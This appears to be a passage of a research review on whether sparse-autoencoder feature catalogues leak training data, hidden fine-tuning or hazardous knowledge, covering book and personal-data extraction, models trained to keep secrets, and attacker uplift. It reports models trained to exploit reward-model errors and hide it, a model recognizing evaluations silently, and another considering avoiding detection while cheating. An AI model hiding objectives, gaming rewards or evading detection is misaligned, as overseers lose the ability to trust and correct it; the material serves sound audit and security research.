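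The other rows also extend a rule that Templeton and colleagues measured on single words. The table counts every token of the document where the rule counts mentions of a name, which makes sense only if one feature stays active throughout the document. If each copy counts as a single mention, a hundred copies amount to one mention in ten billion tokens, and it would take 100,000 copies to reach one in ten million. The number of copies needed is therefore uncertain by a factor of about a thousand.

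The document also has to be in the SAE's own training data, which is normally much smaller than the model's. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the first 8 billion tokens of The Pile. In a random sample of that size, a document with 100 copies in a trillion tokens would appear 0.8 times on average. An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for a document that appears once or not at all in its training data.

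Document features also seem unlikely given what SAEs do learn. Dooms and Wilhelm found that most features in one layer of GPT-2 small responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Paulo and Belrose found that the least frequently active features tend to be those that no other SAE shares. Whether a rare document gets a feature could therefore depend largely on the SAE's random seed.

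The Claude dictionaries contain features for individual people. Templeton and colleagues show examples including Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln and Amelia Earhart, all of whom many different documents mention. The passages for these features include forum comments and film dialogue about the person. Similarly, a feature labelled with the title of a famous novel probably reflects reviews and discussions at least as much as the text itself, so the label is poor evidence that the model can recite the novel.

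### Measuring memorization

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a piece of training text if its weights store that text in some form. Extraction happens when the model reproduces the text in its output. A model can memorize text that nobody manages to extract.

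The standard test for memorization takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 37 words). The length matters because a good model can correctly predict short continuations that weren't in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much apparent memorization is due to such predictions by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended.

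| Length of continuation | Reproduced, training text | False-positive rate, later text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With ten tokens, false positives, measured on text the model can't have memorized, therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, they almost disappear, and the only one found turned out to be text that was in the training data.

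Cooper and colleagues then tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. They calculated the probability *p* that the model would write a passage, rather than waiting for it to do so. They compared each book with a newer one by the same author, published after the training data ended. They counted a passage as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any original passage in the newer book. By this measure, the memorized share was 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*.

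Much of this text is out of reach in practice. The chance that a passage appears at least once in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about *n* = 3/*p* attempts. Some passages that count as memorized have probabilities around 10⁻²¹, so they would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, or 18.7% allowing small differences.

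The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, was also in Llama's training data, but the team found effectively no memorization of it. Even if a catalogue proved that a model had trained on a book, that would not show the model had memorized it.

### Books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In the best single run for each model, they recovered these shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

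| Model | Share of the book | Had to get around safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The table isn't a fair comparison of the models, because the settings differed. Its results also aren't typical of books, because the researchers mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The results may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced all four.

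*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning on other books, but this figure is probably too high. Cooper objects that the measure counts matches of only five words and pools them across about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed plot summaries, which could give away some of the wording, and the study had no control using books the models had never seen. These objections seem strong, especially given the false positives at ten tokens. Cooper does accept the separate finding that the models sometimes reproduced hundreds of consecutive words.

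Larger models generally memorize more. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), one measure of extraction for *The Great Gatsby* rose from 1.2% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 20.9% in the 70-billion-parameter version. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* summarises research which found that extraction also increases with the number of copies of a document in the training data. The documents most likely to get their own feature are therefore also among the easiest to extract. Many of them will be famous texts that people would think to try without a catalogue. A private document that appears hundreds of times in the developer's data would be a worrying exception.

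### Personal data

Most published memorization rates for personal data come from open models. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested whether the Pythia models could reproduce 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numeric addresses of computers on a network) from their training data. Given the text before each one, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model 2.7%.

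*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) queried GPT-J, which was also trained on the Enron emails, 5,000 times and obtained 374 different email addresses that appear in those emails. The study counts only addresses verified in this way, because a model will readily produce plausible addresses that don't exist.

This caution applies to a more alarming result from Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*. When they asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, it gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. Celebrities' birthdays are usually public, however, and a consistent answer can be wrong, so the rates for true addresses may be lower.

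The evidence for commercial models is mostly individual cases. Ha and colleagues mention that the chatbot Grok revealed an adult performer's legal name and date of birth. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (2026) cites Nasr and colleagues, who extracted training data, including personal data, from commercial models.

Ha and colleagues also observe that a birthday or an address is private because of its link to a person. The person's name and a list of the city's streets may both be public. A catalogue could have one record for a judge and another for a street without connecting them. Example passages are more dangerous in this respect because one sentence can contain both the judge and the street.

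### Features tied to private facts

Several studies have looked for features behind personal data to stop models from revealing it. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) taught two Gemma 2 models 1,500 invented facts, such as the social security number of a fictitious person. Their method, FeatureErase, runs these facts through the model to find which features are active, then zeroes the model weights most closely tied to those features.

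After the erasure, the models failed about 80% of the questions about the invented facts, compared with about 65% when the team erased neurons instead. On reworded questions, the failure rates were about 70% and 25%. The models still answered roughly 60–70% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with about 20% after erasing neurons. That is far better, but still a lot of damage for a method meant to remove particular facts.

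Chen and colleagues started from known facts and looked for features. A catalogue reader would have to start from a feature and work out an unknown fact, which is much harder. The SAEs also seem to have been trained before the models learned the invented facts. If so, none of the features could have been specific to these fictitious people, and the method must have relied on more general ones, perhaps for names or identification numbers.

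*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) casts doubt on whether such features have any special role. The researchers trained three open models on invented clinical notes that ended with a name, patient number, phone number and email address. Three layers per model and four types of data gave 36 cases. In each, they picked the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the private text.

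By that measure alone, 17 of the 36 cases looked like successes. The team then shifted the activations by the same amount in random directions. It also checked whether the private text became less likely relative to other possible outputs. Only one case, a feature for names in Llama 3.1 8B, passed all the tests. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random directions suppressed all four types of data more than the chosen feature did. In three of the nine combinations of model and layer, the same feature ranked first for all four types.

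Picking features by how often they were active just before the private text worked no better. Of 150 such features, 146 had about the same effect as a random direction. The models were small and the SAEs fairly small, so larger dictionaries might do better. Lee and colleagues also trained their SAEs on notes about other invented patients, so that the features would represent types of personal data rather than individuals. A catalogue of these SAEs might have a label such as "patient identification numbers", which would indicate that the model had seen such numbers but not whose they were.

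### The untested step from catalogue to document

No study seems to have tested whether a feature catalogue alone can identify the documents a model has memorized. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model, with a search that ran until August 2026. Their list of explanations used in attacks includes no feature dictionaries or catalogues. The closest entry is a simplified copy of a model, released to help people understand the original. Such a copy can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues note that this risk persists after release, because limits on queries no longer offer protection.

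Researchers could test this on an open model with public training data, such as OLMo or Pythia. They would build a catalogue of its labelled features, note every document and person that the labels single out, and measure how much of the associated text the model has memorized. For comparison, they would need documents that have no feature of their own but are equally common in the training data and equally well known. Otherwise the catalogue would seem to detect memorization when it had only detected fame or repeated copies.

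## Whether features reveal hidden training and unreleased product behaviour

A model memorizes documents mostly during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. The developer then fine-tunes it on smaller sets of examples to turn it into a product. A feature catalogue of an unreleased model might reveal what the model learned during fine-tuning.

The table lists four things a developer might want to keep private before a release, with an invented example of each. The last column is for the case where the SAE's training text and the example passages both come from the ordinary web.

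| Secret | Example | What the catalogue would probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A companion with a name and a teasing manner | Features for teasing and for fictional companions |
| Trained-in rule | Never recommend a certain rival's products | Features for the rival and for shopping advice |
| Tool format | A private notation for placing orders in a shop | Nothing, or a vague label about code |
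| Planned product | A tax adviser for small firms | Features for tax law |

Almost every large model has features for tax law, so finding them is not evidence that a developer plans to sell tax advice. A catalogue lists concepts but not the links between them, so it would not show the rule about the rival, which links two concepts. The notation for placing orders may occur only in the developer's own examples. An SAE trained on web text would then have no examples from which to learn a feature for it. Even if such a feature existed, it would not activate on web text and would be counted as dead.

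### Features for the assistant itself

An SAE trained without chat data, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, can still capture some of how a chat product works. When Templeton and colleagues asked the fine-tuned Claude about itself in its chat format, the active features included ones for AI, robots, consciousness, emotions, confinement and ghosts. Another feature, for dialogue and assistants, seemed to support Claude's assistant persona. When the team set that feature's activation far below zero, Claude dropped its usual manner and answered more like a human.

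The web is full of writing about thinking machines, so pretraining alone could have produced all of these features. Fine-tuning may only have connected them to the character Claude plays. Someone reading the catalogue would find a label about ghosts among millions of others, with no sign that the feature is active when Claude talks about itself. Even with that information, an active feature for dangerous AI wouldn't mean Claude has malicious goals, as the team points out.

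### Three models with a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested much more directly whether features reveal hidden training. They fine-tuned open models to use a secret while denying knowledge of it, then measured how much various tools helped another model guess the secret.

| Model | Built on | Secret | Examples that teach it |
|---|---|---|---|
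| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | A word, such as "gold", that the model hints at but never writes | 300 |
| Secret Side Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | An instruction in the prompt, written in the Base64 code, that the model follows but won't explain | 43,092 |
| User Gender | Gemma 2 9B | The user's gender, which the model's advice takes for granted | 500 |

The gender model most closely resembles a real product with an undisclosed assumption. When asked how much iron the user needs, the version that assumes a female user recommends 18 mg a day, and the version that assumes a male user recommends 8 mg. Both refuse when asked for the user's gender. Further training examples taught each model not to reveal its secret when pressed. On tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as untuned models given it in their prompts, so they had clearly learned it.

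The guessing model was always smaller than the model with the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for and shown one prompt and one reply. It had one guess at the word, chose between two options for the gender, and had five guesses at the instruction, scored by how similar the best guess was to the real instruction.

In some trials the guesser also got the labels of active features. Hundreds of features can be active at once, and many of them are active on almost everything, so the team ranked them with this formula:

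score(f) = (average activity of f on the selected tokens) × log(1 / d)

Here d is the activation density of feature *f*. In an invented example, a feature for questions has an average activity of 10 and is active on 20% of tokens, so it scores 10 × log 5, or about 16. A feature for women's clothing has an average activity of 4 but is active on 0.05% of tokens, so it scores 4 × log 2,000, or about 30, and ranks higher.

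The researchers chose tokens where they expected the secret to be present inside the model. For the gender model, they used words such as "I" and "my" in the user's question. For the Taboo model, they used the markers that open its reply, and for the third model, they used the encoded instruction. The guesser received 200 labels for gender, 50 for the secret word and at most five for the instruction.

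### What the labels added

The first set of tests used ordinary requests, such as asking the Taboo model for a hint. The table compares labels with tokens that the team obtained in three ways. The team looked up the tokens closest to the vectors of the top-ranked features, looked up the tokens closest to the activation itself, and used the logit lens, which computes the next token the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer.

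| What the guesser had | Secret word | Encoded instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1% | 23.7 | 51.8% |
| Also feature labels | 62.4% | 19.9 | 85.4% |
| Also tokens near the feature vectors | 84.7% | 35.0 | 57.6% |
| Also tokens near the activation | 85.1% | 48.8 | 55.7% |
| Also tokens from the logit lens | 84.0% | 18.5 | 68.2% |
| Also feature labels, but from the untuned model's activity | 19.0% | 6.0 | 50.0% |

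Labels helped with two of the three secrets, but some kind of token helped more than labels with the word and the instruction. Cywiński and colleagues explain that tokens are direct evidence of a particular word, while labels are broader and vary in quality. Labels probably did so much better on gender because it is a broad concept. If the same holds for products, labels would be more likely to reveal whom a product serves than the exact wording of a rule.

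The second set of tests used prompts that pressed the model to reveal its secret. The Taboo model can refuse such a request without representing the word internally, so an internal method may have nothing to find.

| What the guesser had | Secret word | Encoded instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Also feature labels | 1.4% | 26.3 | 87.0% |
| Also tokens, best method | 4.1% | 52.2 | 66.2% |
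| Also new text from the model, best method | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

The methods in the last row need no access to the model's internals. The most successful methods had the model continue a partly written conversation, and they scored above 90 for both the instruction and the gender. They did badly on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Combining them with a request for the word in another language worked notably better.

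These secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning. The paper acknowledges that knowledge acquired over long training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to find. Each trial also allowed only one exchange, although a person could learn a lot from a longer conversation.

### The same catalogue for every secret

All the labels in this experiment came from public SAEs that other groups had trained on the original models. The labels and densities for Gemma came from Neuronpedia and did not depend on the secrets, so the female version, the male version and the untuned model shared one catalogue.

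With only that catalogue, a guesser could do no better than 50% on gender. The information was in the activation log, which listed the features active when the tuned model read the word "my". In the control, which ranked the same labels by the untuned model's activity, the guesser scored 50.0% on gender. For the secret word, the control labels were misleading and more than halved the success rate.

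An enclave researcher could easily export such a log by accident. For a table of "the 200 most notable features in our test conversations", someone chose the rows by running the secret model, even though the table looks like an extract from the catalogue. The order of the rows matters too, since it may come from the same runs.

### When the SAE's text contains the secret

A catalogue can be more revealing if its SAE was trained on the developer's own data. The best evidence comes from a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic trained to have a hidden objective. Its pretraining text included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training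 taught the Haiku variant to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide that it was doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which AI agents audited this model. The agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training text lacked those documents. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating training text.

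In the team's own tests, SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward model errors, the idea that connected the habits. Searching the training text directly was very effective. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

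The danger depends largely on what the enclave researcher used to build the catalogue. A record labelled "chocolate in recipes" is harmless, but one labelled "errors in reward models" that includes passages from the invented study would reveal most of the secret.

### Descriptions by a copy of the model

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put an activation into words and rebuild it from the description, found the hidden objective without the training data. Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model, the second one shortened. With a description *z* of an activation *h* and a rebuilt activation ĥ(z), training minimizes the average of

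loss = ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The describing model gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. This reward doesn't require the description to be readable English, so both copies first train on text summaries, and a penalty keeps the description from becoming gibberish.

The researchers trained the Haiku variant's NLA only on generic text. When they applied it at the token where the model's reply begins, it still described the model's habits as known errors in reward models, and sometimes named the Oxford study. This is probably because the describing model started as a copy of the Haiku variant, so its weights already contained knowledge of the documents.

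Agents with the NLA identified the root cause more often than agents without it. Anthropic's article gives the success rates only in a chart, but Noqta, a technology site, puts them at 12–15% with the NLA and under 3% without it. If those figures are right, most audits still failed. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found. The output of an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned many of the habits but not reward models.

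NLAs also exposed a mistake in Anthropic's training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. In the Russian case, this began before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples in the data. Outsiders with the same descriptions could have suspected the same thing but could not have checked the training data.

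NLAs often invent details. One NLA, describing a text about Korean history, named a source that the text didn't mention. The researchers put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur at several tokens. An outsider who used a few descriptions to work out the exact terms of a planned product would probably identify the subject but get some of the terms wrong.

Descriptions can also reveal how a model treats its tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 recognized an evaluation without saying so in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Some descriptions named the benchmark. Anthropic reports that when a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task, the NLA's descriptions included thoughts about avoiding detection. A developer might well want to keep such findings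 inside an enclave until it had dealt with them, but the public has a stronger interest in them than in a product's tone of voice.

The NLA is more sensitive than any text it produces, because its describing model is a retrained copy of the closed model. A researcher who exported that copy would be exporting something very close to the closed model's weights.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can leave marks on a model's activations even for text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they averaged the difference between the two activations:

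δⱼ = average over all texts of [hⱼ(after) − hⱼ(before)]

The texts have different subjects, so most of what is particular to one text cancels out, leaving whatever fine-tuning adds every time.

The team translated this difference into tokens and also added it to the tuned model's activations to see how its writing changed. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the team added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a barista joke with text about cakes.

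An AI agent then used these clues to guess what each of 33 test models had learned. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, and their secrets ranged from a love of cats to false facts. The agent did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim as agents that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times as well at identifying specific details. The paper-summary site Papernotes gives these rates:

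| Agent | Broad aim | Specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow training set share something, and the model learns to predict it in all text. Removing the constant difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model then learned the fine-tuning material less well.

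The experiments on secret-keeping models independently support this. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated data, and internal methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. For the results above, they added ten times as much ordinary chat data as secret data.

A general-purpose assistant learns from a very broad mixture of data, so the traces of its training should be much weaker than those in the 33 test models. A model that a developer has tuned for a single customer or task is more like the test models. If that model is still secret, its activations on random web text could be enough to reveal its purpose.

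Such a trace could enter a catalogue through the activation densities. Suppose fine-tuning makes a feature for baking active on the first five tokens of every text. In texts of 1,000 tokens, this would add 0.5% to the feature's density. If its normal density is 0.02%, the new one would be about 26 times as high, and a reader with both figures would notice. Minder and colleagues worked with activation differences rather than densities, so the example shows only how a leak might happen. It suggests that densities from a tuned model deserve more care than public ones from the original model, even when both are measured on the same text.

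### Comparing two versions

An outsider with feature catalogues for the old and new versions of a model could look for what the developer changed by finding labels that appear in only one catalogue. This works badly if a new SAE was trained for each version, because changing only the random seed can replace more than half of the features. Most of the differences might therefore appear even if the model had stayed the same.

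Using one dictionary for both versions avoids this problem. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) did this with an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning. The sets of active features before and after fine-tuning differed significantly, even though the activations themselves pointed in almost the same direction. Because a shared dictionary gives both versions the same labels, an export can reveal the change only if it includes densities or other measures of activity for both.

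OpenAI has used this kind of comparison to study misbehaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a comparison of a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning. The researchers picked out the features whose activity had changed most, then tested which of these influenced the model's answers. The earlier study using this method found that persona features could control whether the model behaved badly. A persona that a developer had deliberately trained into a model might stand out in the same way.

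A dictionary from the old version could still miss something new in the tuned model. In a 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an Anthropic team instead continued training the old dictionary on either the new data or the new model. Features that hardly move probably still have the same function, while those that move a lot are candidates for what has changed. The team followed the features through different sequences of these steps to separate the effect of the new text from that of the new model. If the researcher had changed both at once, a catalogue reader couldn't separate the two effects. The method relies on the vectors, so it wouldn't work with an export of labels alone.

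Neurons are easier to compare because fine-tuning doesn't normally renumber them, so neuron 4,217 in a given layer is still neuron 4,217 afterwards. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its original. The test models had hidden triggers, broadly bad behaviour learned from narrow data, or preferences picked up from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and some of the methods used the weights without running the model on any text.

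They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. If this is also true of closed models, a tuned model's neuron labels would look much like the original's, so the labels alone would reveal little about the tuning. But the neurons' vectors are part of the weights, so someone who obtained them for both versions could subtract one set from the other and see which neurons fine-tuning changed most.

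### Rules that only one model has

Feature dictionaries can also help compare models from different companies. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on two models at once, with one section for shared features and a separate section for each model's own. Earlier tools tended to force matches between the two models' features, so they could miss a concept that only one model had.

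When the researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material that only the OpenAI model had. Turning it down made the model attempt the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", although it produced only a short snippet before it began to make things up. Turning it up made the model treat the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted. The feature seems to control a real rule of conduct, which a developer might not want to announce early.

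The method also found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in all five repetitions, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism in four of five. These features are much more stable than the typical feature in a pair of separately trained SAEs, but they are striking examples that the researchers chose to follow up.

A single comparison can flag thousands of features, and only a small fraction may correspond to behaviour that matters. Anthropic also notes that the method doesn't show whether a developer deliberately trained a behaviour or it emerged from the data. The researchers had to turn the copyright feature up and down in a running model to learn what it did. Someone with only the feature list could read the label and suspect a rule, but couldn't test it on an unreleased model.

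### Claude's character document

In late November 2025, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Richard Weiss posted a long text on the forum LessWrong. It described the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have, and how Claude should weigh the wishes of businesses against those of users. Weiss had obtained it from the model through ordinary paid access. Repeated attempts produced nearly the same wording, which would be surprising if the model had been making it up.

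Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, soon confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but were mostly faithful to the original. In January 2026 Anthropic published a later version as Claude's constitution.

A catalogue based on web text would have been a poor way to discover this document. It might have had labels about honesty, AI safety and helpful assistants, but so would catalogues of many other models, and such labels would not have revealed the document's wording. Example passages taken from Anthropic's training documents could have reproduced parts of it word for word, even before the model was released and customers could query it.

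## Whether a catalogue would help an attacker

Weiss got Claude's character document by asking the model for it. An attacker can ask for dangerous knowledge too, and the worry is that a catalogue would show them what to ask for. A label helps in this way only if the model has useful knowledge of the subject, the attacker can get it out, and the attacker probably wouldn't have tried that subject without the label. The label "biological weapons" doesn't meet the last condition, because anyone planning to make such a weapon has already thought of the subject.

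### Types of information hazard

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Five of the types of hazard it describes apply to a feature catalogue.

| Type | What creates the risk | Where it could arise in a catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint | Example passages |
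| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without the details | A narrow label that names a method or a practical problem |
| Attention hazard | Drawing attention to something especially potent, even if it is already public | A list of hazard labels, or a search that produces one |
| Enemy hazard | An enemy who becomes stronger by learning something | Any of the above, if an attacker reads it |
| Intellectual property hazard | A rival firm that obtains a company's trade secrets | Vectors, densities, or features of an unreleased product |

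The first three types describe the form the information takes and the last two describe who gains from it, so one label can belong to several types. For weapons knowledge, the attention hazard matters most. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and that pointing to a few potent ones shortens the search. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, for example, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. Defenders' conclusions are more useful to an adversary when the defenders are better at identifying the worst vulnerabilities.

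By this reasoning, a full list of 12 million labels is a fairly weak attention hazard, because it gives harmless topics as much prominence as pathogens. A list of 200 hazard features that experts have picked out for a safety paper is a stronger one, although it contains far less information. Adding a search function makes the full list more hazardous, because readers can then find the labels for dangerous topics more easily.

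Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. A feature wrongly labelled as hazardous would waste an attacker's time, so labelling errors offer a little protection. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

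### How much searching a catalogue could save

A made-up example gives a sense of the size of the attention hazard. An attacker has a list of *N* specialised subjects, and the model would give real help with *K* of them. If the attacker tries the subjects in random order, the average number of attempts up to and including the first success is

attempts = (N + 1) / (K + 1)

If 10 of 200 subjects are useful, an attacker who tries them in random order needs an average of 201/11, or about 18.3, attempts to reach a useful one. If a catalogue has labels for 40 of the subjects, including 8 of the useful ones, trying those 40 first reduces the average to 41/9, or about 4.6. The catalogue therefore saves the attacker about 14 attempts.

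If each attempt is a question that takes a minute, the catalogue saves an attacker less than fifteen minutes. The saving would matter much more if the developer closed an account after a few suspicious requests. Most of the disagreement about whether catalogues help attackers is probably about how much time and risk each attempt involves, which depends on the developer's monitoring and hardly at all on the catalogue.

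The example makes two assumptions that favour the catalogue. The first is that the model is more likely to be able to help with labelled subjects than with others. A label shows that the model recognizes a topic, which is poor evidence that it can help with it. If the 40 labelled subjects were no more useful than the rest, the search would save nothing. The second assumption is that the attacker works through a list. An attacker with a specific project needs answers to the problems that come up, whether or not those problems have labels.

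### Chat access, a catalogue, or the weights

What a catalogue adds depends on what else the attacker has.

| | Chat only | Chat and catalogue | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model questions | Yes, under the developer's safeguards | Yes, under the developer's safeguards | Yes, without the developer's monitoring |
| Search feature labels | No | Yes | Yes, after making a dictionary |
| See which features a text activates | No | No | Yes |
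| Change the model's activations or weights | No | No | Yes |

An attacker with only the chat interface can already draw on a lot of published information. Textbooks and review articles describe a field's main subjects and the problems specialists work on. Public benchmarks are more specific. Li and colleagues, for instance, divide WMDP's biology questions into six named categories and give the number of questions in most of them.

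An attacker can also find out what a model knows by asking it. For ordinary subjects, this works better than looking for features. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could name even the London boroughs that had no feature of their own. The model may refuse to answer questions about dangerous subjects, which reveals less than an answer would. But a refusal specific to the subject suggests that the model recognizes it, which is about as much as a label would show.

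An attacker who also has the catalogue can search an exported file without the developer seeing the searches, whereas the developer can see what people ask its chat service. The attacker may also learn an unfamiliar technical term from a narrow label. If the model responds that it has no knowledge of a subject, a label for that subject could persuade the attacker to keep trying, though the response might be accurate.

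A catalogue of labelled features does not by itself let an attacker extract the model's dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that someone who uses a model through a developer's interface receives at most its output and token probabilities, not its activations. Without access to the activations, that person can't amplify the feature behind an interesting label. In the experiments on models with secrets, the best text-only methods outperformed feature labels, even though those labels came with a log of the model's activity.

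How much a catalogue would help an attacker also depends on their background. An expert would understand a narrow label but probably know the term already. A novice might learn something new from it but would struggle to tell a genuine record from a false one, or a correct answer from a plausible mistake. The person most likely to benefit is between the two, perhaps a trained biologist from a neighbouring field, but textbooks also serve that reader well.

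An attacker with the weights has little use for someone else's catalogue, because they can train an SAE and label its features automatically at little cost. They can also retrain the model, which makes knowing where to look less important. Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to an open model, then trained it further on computer-related text, and its score on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge recovered. They present unlearning as a protection for closed models and acknowledge that it doesn't prevent this relearning once the weights are public.

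### Searching labels for biology and cybersecurity

The best evidence that labels can serve as an index to hazardous subjects comes from a defensive experiment. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, wanted Gemma 2 2B to fail WMDP questions without losing its other abilities. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, uses a set of chosen features to decide whether a text is about the unwanted subject. For a text *x*, it computes

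ρ(x) = (tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active) / (all tokens in x)

If ρ(x) exceeds a threshold, the method pushes all the chosen features far below zero on every token of the text. Otherwise it does not intervene. Earlier SAE methods intervened at any token where a chosen feature was active, which did more damage to harmless text.

In the main version, the team chose the features by comparing their activity on biology papers and Wikipedia. They tested the method on 522 biology questions that the unmodified model answered correctly for every ordering of the answer options.

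| Method | Hazardous biology questions still correct | General questions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' SAE method | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the method removed nearly all of the model's advantage.

A second version chose features by their labels instead of their activity. Muhamed and colleagues searched Neuronpedia for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the top 20 features for each from a dictionary of about 16,000. They report that this version also outperformed RMU and the earlier SAE method on both subjects, though they give its scores only in a chart. It still involved some tuning, because they tried nine thresholds and picked the best for each subject (60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity).

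A plain search over automated labels, using two words and no expertise, found features good enough to control what the model could answer, even though many individual labels are unreliable. This is a reason for anyone worried about attackers to take label search seriously.

The labels are much less alarming. Typical biology labels were "Scientific terms and concepts related to biology" and terms for cellular functions or gene expression. None named a pathogen, a toxin or a weapon. These labels would fit any biology textbook, although Muhamed and colleagues describe them as core concepts of biosecurity risks. The cybersecurity search found features for encryption and cyber threats, but at least six of its 20 results were about technology or computing in general, and one was about national security.

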